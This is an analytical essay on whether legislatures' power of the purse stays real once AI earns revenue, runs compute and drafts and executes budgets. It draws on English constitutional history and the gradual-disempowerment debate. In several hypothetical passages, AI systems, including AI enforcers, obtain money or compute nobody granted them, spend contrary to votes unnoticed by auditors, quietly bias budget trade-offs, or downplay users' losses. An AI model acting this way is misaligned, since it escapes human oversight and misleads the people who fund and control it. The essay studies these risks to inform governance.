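# Human Control of Spending When AI Produces the Resources and Runs the Budget

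## What a budget controls, and when spending authority is real

The power of the purse is control over a body through the right to grant, limit or refuse its funds. Legislatures hold it over governments, governments over their agencies, and boards over whatever they fund. It is one of the older checks on powerful institutions, and it is useful because the funder need not foresee everything the funded body will do, as long as that body has to come back for more money. AI calls this arrangement into question because it may come to produce much of the wealth that governments tax, supply the computing power they run on, and draft and carry out their budgets. People could still vote on spending under those conditions, but whether their votes would decide anything is an open question.

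### The stages of a public budget

Democracies share a basic budget routine, which the OECD's *Effective budget oversight* describes for its mostly rich member countries. The government proposes a budget, parliament turns it into legal limits, and the government spends within those limits and accounts for the money afterwards. In more detail, the routine has six steps (raising revenue, proposing, voting, releasing funds, paying and auditing), and the person who can stop or divert the money changes from one step to the next.

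A government needs the legislature's consent to raise revenue, because every tax requires a law. In Britain, the proceeds have gone since 1787 into one account, the Consolidated Fund, from which the government pays for public services, according to HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates* (2026), the manual for officials who draw up spending requests. A common account makes it harder for a department to keep a separate fund of its own.

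The right to propose spending is an important power, especially where the legislature cannot freely amend the proposal. Under a rule that dates from 1713, only the Crown, in practice a minister, may ask the British House of Commons for money. Members may move to cut a request but not to raise it. The United States Congress can rewrite the president's entire proposal, while the legislatures of Canada and Ireland have no formal power to amend the budget.

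A successful vote produces an appropriation, a legal decision that lets a body spend a stated sum on a stated purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025) describes appropriations as usually limited in amount, period and purpose. The period matters because a body must ask again once it ends. British departments, for example, lose any authority they have not used by the end of the financial year.

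After a legislature votes for spending, someone must still release the money. In the United States, the Treasury and the White House budget office distribute it to the agencies, according to *Budget Day Is Around the Corner* (2016) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A president can interfere at this stage by withholding the funds. Under a 1974 statute, the president may ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. In Stanford Law School's *Congress's Power of the Purse and the Trump Administration* (2026), the constitutional scholar Zachary Price described how the administration made such a request for foreign aid within the last 45 days of the fiscal year, and the authority to spend expired before Congress had agreed to anything. Price thinks this was unlawful.

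Government agencies also have some choice in how they spend the money they are given. Congress often votes a single sum for several programmes, and the courts will not review how an agency divides it unless the statute restricts the split. British departments may likewise move money between headings within one voted limit. Auditors examine the spending afterwards, so an audit has force mostly through its influence on the next vote.

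### How Parliament won control of the Crown's money

Seventeenth-century England is the standard example of a legislature acquiring this power, though for most of the century it did not work very well. Contemporaries expected the king to "live on his own", paying for government out of Crown lands, customs duties and feudal dues. By 1617 these sources were no longer enough. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives revenue of £450,000 against spending of £486,000. Parliament's influence depended on this shortfall, so the Stuart kings looked for ways to cover it without Parliament.

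In 1625 Parliament granted the new king, Charles I, the customs for one year only instead of for life. Charles kept collecting them anyway. According to UK Parliament's chronology *1603-1640*, he imposed a forced loan in 1626 and imprisoned many who would not pay. In 1628 he assented to the Petition of Right, in which the Commons condemned taxation without consent, and in 1629 he dissolved Parliament. He then ruled for eleven years without calling another. Royal income rose from £600,000 to £900,000 a year, according to The National Archives, helped by new customs duties, the sale of monopolies, and "ship money", a naval levy that Charles extended from the coast to every county. North and Weingast judge that the higher customs alone almost made the Crown solvent in the 1630s. They also point out that by withholding grants, Parliament drove the king to search harder for other money.

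War with the Scots ended the experiment. Charles summoned Parliament in April 1640 and dissolved it on 5 May, confident of finding funds elsewhere, including a loan from Spain. The loan fell through, as History of Parliament's *1640 (Apr.)* recounts, and the Scots won. By the autumn Charles owed the occupying army £850 a day and had to call Parliament again. Parliament's formal rights had hardly changed since the spring, but the king had run out of other ways to raise money.

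Civil war, a republic and the return of the monarchy in 1660 did not settle the matter. By 1671 interest and routine expenses were using up all of Charles II's income, and Parliament would not grant more. According to Quinn's *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, Charles instead made a secret treaty with Louis XIV of France, who supplied cash in return for an alliance against the Dutch.

The lasting change came after 1688, when the Dutch commander William of Orange took the throne from James II and needed a great deal of money for a war against France. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, argues that the decisive device was the time limit. Parliament granted William the customs for six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five. To measure how much this mattered, Cox computes the value of Parliament's threat to stop paying as a share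 of the Crown's income:

$$\frac{T(1+r)^{-n}}{P+T}$$

Here *T* is the yearly revenue that Parliament can end, *n* the number of years before it can do so, *P* the yearly revenue that the Crown keeps whatever Parliament does, and *r* the rate at which the Crown discounts the future, which Cox sets at 10 percent. For James II, who had most of his revenue for life, the share is about 7 percent. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox treats £0.7 million as permanent. Parliament could end the other £2.2 million within a year, so their share is 69 percent. Under this formula, a funder loses control when the body it funds gains more income of its own or when the time between votes grows.

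Besides keeping its grants short, Parliament wrote purposes into its money bills, audited the accounts, and in 1693 obtained a veto over new public debt, because a king who could borrow freely could replace taxes with loans. Cox believes that specifying purposes and auditing accounts would have been wasted effort without a credible threat of punishment. The Crown benefited too, because Parliament was willing to grant more money once it could control it. By 1700 tax receipts had reached three times their 1665–1685 average.

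Scholars still argue over what the Glorious Revolution changed. North and Weingast stress the security of property and of loans to the state, Cox stresses Parliament's tight control of the Crown's funds, and Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, stresses a settled coalition of elites. On any of these readings, Parliament could constrain the Crown by refusing funds only when the Crown needed money, could not easily get it elsewhere, and had to show how it had spent it. Even then, cutting off funds with an army in the field could lose the war, so Parliament came to prefer forcing out ministers and kept refusal in reserve.

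Spending authority also depends on the ruler lacking the force to override it. North and Weingast doubt that the opposition to Charles I would have succeeded if he had commanded a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. Such an army was the body best able to overthrow the people paying for it, and when Parliament legalised one in 1689, it granted the expenses for only a year ahead. HM Treasury traces the annual vote on spending to that decision.

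### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what is decided and done. In 1625 Parliament had formal authority over the customs but very little real authority. Authority is nominal when it exists in law but no longer changes outcomes.

The shift from one to the other can happen without anyone defying the law. Price's lecture at Stanford Law School describes a nineteenth-century American practice known as the coercive deficiency, in which agencies committed more money than Congress had granted, then asked Congress to make up the difference. The agencies always acknowledged that only Congress could provide the funds, but Congress often felt it had no choice once the commitments had been made. Ending the practice required the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money they do not yet have, and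 a 1921 reform of the whole budget process.

A funder's authority is more likely to be real than nominal if it can refuse funding, redirect the money, and find out what the body it funds did.

The effect of rejecting a budget depends on the reversion point, which is what happens by default if the proposed budget fails. In Finland, the government can spend for an interim period on the basis of its own proposal, so a rejection has little effect on it at first. In Germany, the government carries on at the level of the last approved budget. In the United States, agencies without an appropriation have to stop most of their work, so a rejection does serious harm to the government and to everyone who relies on those agencies.

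Redirecting money means moving it to a purpose that the body would not have chosen. A legislature that can only accept or reject a whole package may control the total, but whoever wrote the package controls most of its contents. Economists have modelled how authority shifts towards the better-informed party, and this applies directly to budgets that AI systems prepare.

Overseeing a budget includes finding out where money comes from as well as where it goes. Charles II's French subsidy was useful to him partly because it was secret, since Parliament could hardly bargain over income it did not know about. Reserves and contingency funds pose a milder version of this problem in modern governments. The OECD singles them out because they let ministers spend without first consulting parliament.

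If Cox is right about the 1690s, the power to refuse is the most important of the three, because the other two are worth having only with it. Without it, a funder can't stop any spending, even if it sees all of it.

### Money, compute and AI enforcers

Money is only a claim on real resources. A vote of a billion pounds lets a body buy engineers' time, chips or electricity from whoever has them, but it doesn't create any of these. The vote achieves nothing if nobody will sell, and a body that already has what it needs, or can take it, doesn't need the vote. The Stuart kings, for example, used an old right called purveyance, which let royal agents take goods at prices well below the market. North and Weingast call this an "unvoted" tax, and it was worth £40,000 a year to the Crown in the 1620s.

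The most important resources for an AI system are compute (the chips, and the time on them, that the system needs to run) and the energy that powers the chips. A budget that covers only money can miss both. In an American government shutdown, agencies close because they may not commit to paying wages without an appropriation, and the law mostly forbids them to accept unpaid work. An AI system draws no wages, so if its agency already owns the chips and has paid for the power, the system can keep running through a lapse in funding until some bill falls due. To affect an AI system as refusing money affects a human workforce, the people voting would also need the power to withdraw compute and electricity.

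This matters most for AI enforcers, which are AI systems built to detect and stop other AI systems that break rules. The reason to build them is that AI systems can act faster, and in greater numbers, than human inspectors can follow, so some people who think about AI risk expect them to be built. But an enforcer able to stop other powerful systems may itself be hard to stop. It may be well aligned with the people who fund it, but they may not be certain that it will do what they want.

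One suggested check on the enforcer is a budget that humans control, and the reasoning is much the same as for the army in 1689. The funders grant the enforcer money, compute and energy for a limited time, review what it did, and then renew the grant or let it lapse, so they do not have to follow each decision it makes. As with the Crown, this works only if the enforcer depends on the grant, has no easy substitute for it, and is open to inspection.

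AI could weaken each of those conditions without any system seizing power. This possibility is part of the wider argument about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces people in them. A budget depends on a resource base, which is the money, computing power, energy and staff or software that a body uses to meet its costs. AI may come to run revenue, compute and allocation. It would run revenue if AI systems earned most of the income that the state taxes, and compute if they operated the data centres and decided which jobs get the chips and the power. Allocation is the work of drafting budgets, releasing payments and checking accounts.

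## The case that human control of spending becomes nominal

If AI systems came to run revenue, compute and allocation, a legislature could still pass a budget every year. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument that its votes would stop changing anything. The paper argues that ordinary adoption, one sensible decision after another, could bring this about even if no AI system disobeys its owners or seizes power, and even if AI never improves in a sudden jump.

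### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments and markets serve people fairly well at present. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to deliberate control, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and partly to these institutions' dependence on people. A government needs its citizens to earn taxable incomes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it loses something when they are poor or unwilling to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than elections do, although it is hard to see because nobody has lived in a society without it.

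AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. A system that can do nearly all cognitive work would leave them far fewer tasks to move to. If AI does most of the work and inventing, it also generates most of the tax revenue, so a government has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper.

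A vote on spending binds the government in law even if the government doesn't need the voters, but it takes effect only if people act on it. A minister who wants to spend money that parliament has refused needs officials to make the payments and possibly soldiers to protect the ministry, and any of them can refuse. Governments also rely on taxpayers who mostly pay without coercion. Once AI systems do the officials' and soldiers' work as instructed, the government can ignore a vote more easily, as Charles I could have with a standing army.

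Redistribution would not obviously help. If the government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would rely on the government for money, and the government would no longer rely on taxing them. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, this gives the state economic leverage over the voters who should be controlling it.

### What people who live on AI income would pay for

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion from incentives. They argue that states and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason. Parents may well still want human teachers, for example, but a government funded by taxes on AI companies gets no return from a better-educated population, so it has no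 financial reason to pay for schools.

The argument is modeled on the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource and little from taxing its people. Oil states have a mixed record, but in *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect the effect of AI to be stronger, because oil runs out and someone has to pump it. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and resources about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies grew to shares like these, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold. The share can't be a sufficient test, though, since they also describe Norway as having escaped the resource curse.

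Drago and Laine accept that incentives don't settle everything, and that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia. Their argument has a more serious gap when applied to spending, because the powerful actors in it are people, at least for a while. If a president or a few company owners decided the whole budget and the electorate had no say, people would still control spending, though not democratically. Kulveit and colleagues argue for the stronger conclusion that even the people in office end up with little say, and a mechanism that takes power from voters doesn't show this by itself, because ministers could keep theirs.

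### A budget year with every vote intact

Suppose a parliament keeps all its formal powers over the budget, and its members debate, amend and vote as they do now.

If most tax revenue comes from a few AI companies, parliament will still pass the tax laws, but the companies will have the bargaining power. In the 1690s Parliament could threaten to withhold money from the Crown because it represented the people who paid. The AI companies could make a similar threat, because they can move profits or data centres to a country with lower rates far more easily than a nation of wage earners can move. Parliament will therefore probably set a rate that the companies will accept.

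People still run the companies, but that might change. In a scenario by Drago and Laine, a firm stops hiring juniors because AI does their work, and later lays off its managers. Eventually its board decides that AI systems run the company better than the executives do. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative. If it happened, the government's income would depend on business decisions that no person makes.

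Next, parliament votes a sum for the computing that its ministries need. But AI systems schedule the data centres and decide second by second which jobs get chips and power and which wait. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could supervise AI labour closely, because it would be too fast, too large and too complex to follow. The sum might also buy less each year, because AI systems could outbid people for energy, land and raw materials, making these more expensive even as the economy gets richer. Parliament might vote the hospitals the same amount as last year and find that it no longer covers their electricity.

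Allocation could be the easiest work to hand to AI, because it consists largely of reading, writing and calculating. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ostensibly make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law is. The last question matters for a budget because a legislator who wants to know whether an appropriation lets a ministry move money between programmes would be asking a system much like the one that drafted it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI. He thinks this may be an improvement in the short run, because politicians who use AI will be more effective and voters will feel better represented.

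After the vote, AI systems interpret the appropriation, release the payments and prepare the accounts. Officials can examine what the systems did, but they may rely on AI to do so. Parliament then bases next year's vote on information from AI systems, as it did this year, and a member who distrusts the proposal has little else to go on.

Nobody breaks the law in this scenario. Whether anyone is still in charge depends on whom the AI systems are aligned with. Kulveit, discussing the paper online, assumed that a government's systems would be aligned with the institution and not with its leader, in which case officials end up rubber-stamping what the systems produce. If the systems were instead aligned with a particular person, such as the president, a republic would become a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects that both the state and its citizens would fight this.

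### Why each step looks attractive

People would have good reasons for each of these changes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to companies that let AI decide about investment and supply, since AI decides faster and a company can copy it for the price of the computing. Employers must also pay social contributions and obey minimum-wage laws for human workers, but not for software. A finance ministry would have reason to use AI systems because they can apply rules consistently and around the clock and, if the government really controls them, they don't take bribes or build up a following as officials sometimes do.

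Governments also compete with each other, so a country that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't. Drago and Laine argue that a universal income would have to be funded largely by taxing AI companies, and that a state that did this could lose ground to states that didn't. They draw on a model by MacInnes and colleagues in which states can't freely choose how to organise themselves, because only competitive arrangements survive.

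Duvenaud thinks this pressure would constrain whichever party won an election. He told Wiblin that candidates would promise to keep humans in the loop, fail to deliver, and lose to others making the same promise. In budgeting, the pressure would mostly be to reduce delay. If a parliament takes three months to examine a request for compute and a rival government approves its own in a day, everyone can see what the slower country lost by waiting, but it is much harder to measure how much control the review provided.

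Tom Davidson, an AI researcher mostly unconvinced by the paper, tried to construct the best version of its argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and found it more convincing than he had expected. His scenario has about twenty leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting AI products for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are only partly aligned with their users. People who let the systems act freely get ahead of those who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that AI systems deserve a share of the economy. More careful people start fewer AI companies and use AI less, so their share of the world's resources shrinks. Kulveit does not think disempowerment requires imperfect alignment with users, but such misalignment makes this version easier to believe, because the AI systems advising users play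 down what the users are losing.

### Whether people could take the work back

Competition might explain why people hand budgets over to AI systems, but not why they couldn't reverse the decision later. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper, proposes that the reason is policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, less visible risks. Sahoo expects AI systems that select information to hold people's attention to make this worse. In this account, institutions then move money from prevention to emergencies, and the analysts who understood the long-term problems leave or get other work. With fewer people able to question AI recommendations, the institutions delegate more. The AI systems keep pursuing the values people originally gave them, and nobody is left with the skill to revise those values.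 Votes are still cast and budgets are still allocated in the end state Sahoo describes.

The core of the argument is a small model:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1-\delta D_t-\alpha U_t)$$

Here *C* is the capacity of people in an institution to contest and change AI recommendations, and *D* is the share of spending decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. *U* is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ*, the yearly loss from delegation, at 8 percent, and *α*, the yearly loss from disuse, at 9 percent. Under full delegation and with no practice, capacity shrinks by 17 percent a year and halves in less than four years. *D* also rises as *C* falls, so lost capacity leads to more delegation, which reduces capacity further. In Sahoo's baseline, capacity takes 15 to 20 years to fall below the level from which it can feasibly recover. With other values of *δ* and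 *α*, this takes 8 to 50 years.

Sahoo regards the conclusion as robust because every choice of values leads to the same end. But the equation allows almost no other end, because no term in it ever raises *C*. The model therefore cannot represent hiring or training, and the irreversibility is an assumption rather than a finding.

The historical evidence is weak as well. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention, which includes preparedness and long-term planning, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 in constant dollars, or from about 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. Those figures imply a total federal budget of roughly $175 billion, but the actual budget is trillions of dollars. Even if prevention spending did fall, AI had little to do with it, and a smaller budget doesn't show that the remaining staff lost the ability to rebuild.

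Still, officials who never draft a budget plausibly get worse at it. How fast this happens, and whether a government could reverse it through retraining, are open questions. Sahoo also makes a good point about formal channels for objecting. If a ministry keeps a register of objections, but the AI systems that review them almost never uphold one, the register may do little except make further delegation look legitimate.

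### The King's revenue

The British king's authority over revenue exists only in name, an example Kulveit raised in the discussion of Davidson's post. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend what they brought in. Officials still collect the money in his name, but he no longer decides what they collect or where it goes. Similarly, AI systems might one day earn, collect and spend money in the name of citizens who have no more say in it than the king has now.

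Another participant replied that kings lost their power through conflict or the threat of it, rather than through quiet drift. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II did the same and was replaced by a successor who accepted limits. France's Louis XVI defied his assembly, and the revolutionaries executed him. Later British kings gave up the rest of their powers peacefully, knowing what had happened to the others. If AI followed this pattern, AI systems would take some countries by force and the rest would surrender without a fight, which is much closer to the usual picture of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment. The participant also allowed for a slower influence, because many of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them came to agree that the people should have more power.

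The reply is right that force mattered, since it took armies to make Charles I give ground and to remove James II. The kings also faced an organised opponent that wanted their power, while gradual disempowerment requires no such opponent. But force explains who lost the throne better than it explains how the Crown lost control of the budget. William III kept his throne and still had to accept short grants to pay for his war. Part of the analogy therefore holds, because control over spending moved towards whoever could supply the money, and the monarchy survived after losing that control. However, the analogy doesn't support the idea that people who hold such power will fail to notice they are losing it, or will give it up without a struggle.

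The coercive deficiency, the overspending by American agencies that Congress felt obliged to cover, is a better example of a legislature quietly losing control of spending. But Congress could see what the agencies were doing and eventually stopped them by law. For the loss to be permanent with AI, something would have to prevent legislatures from doing the same.

### What the conclusion depends on

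Some of the premises are general. AI systems have to be able to do nearly all the work for which governments now need people, and competition has to be strong enough that states and companies can't agree to hold back. For ministers to lose control along with voters, the government's AI systems must also serve the institution and not the people who lead it. Other premises concern budgets in particular:

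- A government that lives on AI income stops answering to its citizens, even if its elections and courts were strong beforehand.
- Cutting off money or compute for AI systems would do so much damage that no legislature is willing to do it.
- Whoever prepares the budget in effect decides it, because members can't get independent advice or write an alternative.
- AI systems can spend money differently from how the legislature voted, and auditors don't find out in time.
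- AI systems, including AI enforcers, can obtain money, compute or energy that no legislature granted them.

Human control could become nominal without all of these being true. A legislature has lost most of its control if refusing funds would do too much damage, or if its AI systems can operate without the money it grants, even if it gets honest advice and perfect accounts. If it can refuse funds without doing too much damage and the AI systems still need the money, AI drafting and loose execution of the budget would weaken its control but leave it some bargaining power. Voters could also lose control while the legislature keeps it, if members no longer have to answer to them.

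## The case that human control of spending survives

People who expect human control of spending to last mostly agree that AI will produce the resources and run the budget, but they doubt that humans must lose control as a result. Legislatures have never produced the money they vote on, and ministers have always relied on officials who know more than they do. If AI systems do what people want, delegating to them may give people more control than they have now. The law also lets people direct resources they did not help produce. Finally, people who see themselves losing power tend to resist.

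### Delegation to AI that does what people want

A finance minister already sets only some priorities and leaves officials to turn them into thousands of budget figures, most of which the minister never looks at. Giving that work to AI reduces the minister's control only if the AI does it less faithfully or less competently than the officials did. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson complains that Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He thinks people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could do better on every count, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake. Members of parliament also read only a small part of what they vote on. AI analysts could read every contract for them and cost several alternative budgets before the vote.

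Davidson also thinks the people at the top would notice if they were losing control. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people run the bodies that matter. If researchers have solved alignment, these people will have truthful AI assistants, cleverer than any human adviser, to warn them. The group is small enough to negotiate, and its members will deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who cheats can expect to suffer for it later. Davidson finds it hard to see, concretely, how Trump, Xi and the heads of AI companies would end up without power. He guesses, without offering a model, that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

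The slowness of the process also reassures Davidson, because people would see the early problems, understand them better than anyone can today, and have AI to help with them. He also doubts that AI would stay only partly aligned for long. Companies could have millions of AI systems work on alignment for years, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people. If those systems were decently aligned, they would make their successors more so. They might sabotage the research if they were badly misaligned, but that is the familiar problem of AI seeking power. Davidson allows for cases in between, such as companies that know how to make AI truthful but choose not to sell it.

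Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection. He argued that an AI system that really served one person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem of gradual disempowerment on its principal's behalf. Duvenaud called this a good objection and granted that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might turn out to be enough.

None of this shows that a parliament in particular would keep control of spending. Davidson accepts that states could lose their reason to care about citizens, and that power could then concentrate among officials, executives and owners of capital. Everything he says about leaders could hold even if thirty people decided all public spending. He suggests that giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could fix many of the oversight problems, but ordinary voters would need access to such systems, and their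 representatives would still need the power to act on the advice.

### Aligned to whom?

Saying that AI does what its principals want doesn't specify who the principals are. Suppose a ministry's AI system releases payments, and parliament has refused money for a programme that the president wants. A system that serves the president personally will pay if the president tells it to. A system that serves an office takes instructions from whoever lawfully holds the post, and only within the powers of that post. It will therefore refuse to pay, and an election can change who instructs it. A system that serves the state as an institution will do what it judges to be good for the state, which could equally mean defying the president or ignoring parliament.

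Kulveit, who expects the institutional kind, argued in the discussion of Davidson's post that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serves it more than controls it, so it is a mistake to picture dozens of people controlling these institutions. Davidson asked what would make a government's AI loyal to the state rather than to the people running it, and why those people wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

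Duvenaud has described one way people could lose control of spending. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some officials want its constitution, the document that sets out its aims, to promote world peace, and others want it to put domestic interests first, so it ends up a muddle of both. Factions then compete to edit the constitution, and the system ends up promoting the growth of a particular power structure, with everyone else permanently marginalized. Nobody chooses to give the AI authority over ministers. This is plausible because budgets already come out of similar bargaining. But factions that can edit the system's aims still have power over it. People would lose control altogether only if the aims became too hard to edit, and Duvenaud's story doesn't explain how that happens.

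Kulveit and Davidson also disagreed about how much alignment it takes to remove the danger. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing so egregiously badly. Davidson replied that if AI resolved such conflicts about as well as a fairly competent person, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. He was less sure about AI that resolved them badly and hid it. Budgets are a difficult case for his view because they consist almost entirely of conflicts between wants. An AI could bias hundreds of small trade-offs between ministries every year without any one of them looking egregious.

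### Whether good advice would be enough

Leaders with honest advisers and obedient systems might still give up control. David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, imagined a leader who agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let AI take over. Leaders who accept such deals become stronger in the short term, which pushes others to accept them too. Davidson replied that this sounded like misalignment, because with aligned AI the leader could hand over to a system that represented the leader's interests. Krueger disagreed, saying that people often pursue selfish, short-term goals and that AI would help them do so more effectively. His main worry, he wrote in the same thread, is that safe AI will perform much worse than unsafe AI. Competition would then stop people from using a solution to alignment even if they had one.

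After Krueger objected that Davidson was holding gradual disempowerment to too high a standard, Davidson edited his summary. He accepted that ordinary economic competition could make cultures more favourable to handing over power, even while people stayed rich, and that people should perhaps demand more of AI than not seeking power. But he was still puzzled about why people could never coordinate to take control back from systems that were not trying to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues think losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other. Davidson asked why the three wouldn't instead keep each other in good order, given that they start that way.

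Duvenaud thinks the disagreement depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. His example is a group of small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to be the first to make a binding threat, and the less sophisticated ones might reject a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear that it would eventually leave them with nothing. Duvenaud says he isn't certain of the answer. Krueger adds that even when cooperation would benefit everyone, there is often no clearly correct way to split the gains.

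Governments would have to agree to keep human review of spending on AI, even though the review is slow. Such an agreement seems easier to negotiate than an end to an arms race but harder to verify, because a parliament can hold three months of hearings without changing the budget.

Good advice also helps only if leaders listen to it, and a participant in the discussion of Davidson's post pointed out that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. A reply suggested that AI advisers would be more likely to fail to warn people about a relative loss of power than about everyone dying. If so, the power of the purse is poorly protected, because a country can lose it while growing richer, without any single year's budget looking alarming.

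### Owning what one does not produce

Pensioners still spend money after they stop working, and shareholders vote on the affairs of companies whose products they could not make. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, used the example of retirees in January 2025, in a forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. As long as the law protects property, people with no useful labour to sell can still own land, businesses and investments, and trade them for what AI systems produce. Barnett compared humanity's position to that of any individual today. The rest of society could easily kill or rob that person, yet most people don't live in fear of this, because society maintains laws that protect individuals. He thinks similar laws could protect people from AI systems that are collectively much stronger.

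Barnett did not claim that people would stay in control, however. He had begun by asking whether gradual, peaceful disempowerment might be a good thing, and his precedent was the aristocracy, which lost influence in the industrial revolution although individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off. If he is right, people could live well on their property in an economy run by AI but might have as little say over public spending as aristocrats have now. Duvenaud draws a gloomier lesson from the same history, telling Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned all the land and had all the political connections but still mostly missed out on the new wealth.

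Davidson's version of the ownership argument is more about control. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, and people own the capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of the compute they run on, and governments can tax anything above that at more than 50 percent. He sees no competitive pressure for AI to own property, because a human owner can let AI run a business with no oversight and still keep the profits. He does expect human ownership to become very concentrated. One remedy he sketches is for the state to give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their incomes would then not depend on a new round of redistribution each year. A government could also tax those incomes, which would give it some reason to care whether its citizens prospered.

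Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, suspected that AI systems would be better at managing capital and would eventually own all of it. Small differences in growth compound. If people own 90 percent of all capital and their holdings grow by 5 percent a year, while capital owned by AI grows by 10 percent, people will own about 47 percent after fifty years. Davidson answers this sort of worry by arguing that people will have AI invest for them, as they now use venture capitalists, so they should get the same returns.

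Duvenaud objected that most people in the United States and Canada had, at the time, no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Another participant replied that the same rules would exclude AI systems at least as strictly, so the people with access would end up wealthier. That seems right, so unequal access threatens most voters but not human ownership itself. A better objection from the thread is that AI systems could blur the line between their own consumption and necessary business spending, which would make their income as hard to tax as corporate profits are. Davidson agreed that this could tip the economy towards what AI systems prefer.

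All these arguments depend on someone enforcing ownership. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat. Kulveit argued that property rights look very stable to people in the United States and Britain but depend on the state enforcing them, so the state matters more once people live on property alone. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. Duvenaud replied that someone who loses their savings but can work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. People without wages would have more to lose from a single act of confiscation, and a government could use that against them.

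Owners can also lose their wealth even when everyone respects their property rights. Duvenaud offers an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of them have human representatives who sincerely work for them. Other humans, who care only about their own growth and security, bid ever larger sums for the land or tax it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The analogy assumes that the representatives are less able to take part in creating wealth than humans who work for themselves. Davidson denies that AI investing on people's behalf would have this disadvantage.

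The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. Judges and police officers own homes and pensions, so they have a stake in the rules they uphold. AI systems that did their work would have no such stake, and ownership would be only as secure as their instructions. The ownership argument therefore depends on whom the enforcing systems serve, and it can't support the case for human control if the argument from alignment fails.

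### Resistance before and after dependence

Strikes, riots and political movements hardly come up in the exchange between Davidson and his critics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds the same gap in the scenarios themselves. Jedlička points out that all the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is positive, so each loss of influence makes the next more likely. The scenario has no negative feedback, in which a loss provokes a response that slows or reverses it.

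This omission can decide what a model predicts. With a term for hiring and training, Sahoo's equation for people's capacity to contest AI recommendations becomes:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1-\delta D_t-\alpha U_t)+\rho\,(1-C_t)$$

Here *ρ* is the share of the missing capacity that an institution restores each year, and full capacity is 1. With Sahoo's loss of 17 percent a year under full delegation and no practice, capacity settles at *ρ*/(*ρ* + 0.17) instead of shrinking towards zero. An institution that restores 5 percent of what is missing each year keeps about 23 percent of its original capacity, and one that restores 17 percent keeps half. Nobody has measured *ρ*, but any value above zero prevents the complete loss that is unavoidable in Sahoo's version.

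Jedlička's evidence for resistance is mostly historical. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He grants that the direct effects were often short-lived. More recently, American screenwriters struck to demand rules on AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data. Workers displaced by AI are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also expects a rival bloc of people whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and he considers open conflict between the two groups one plausible outcome.

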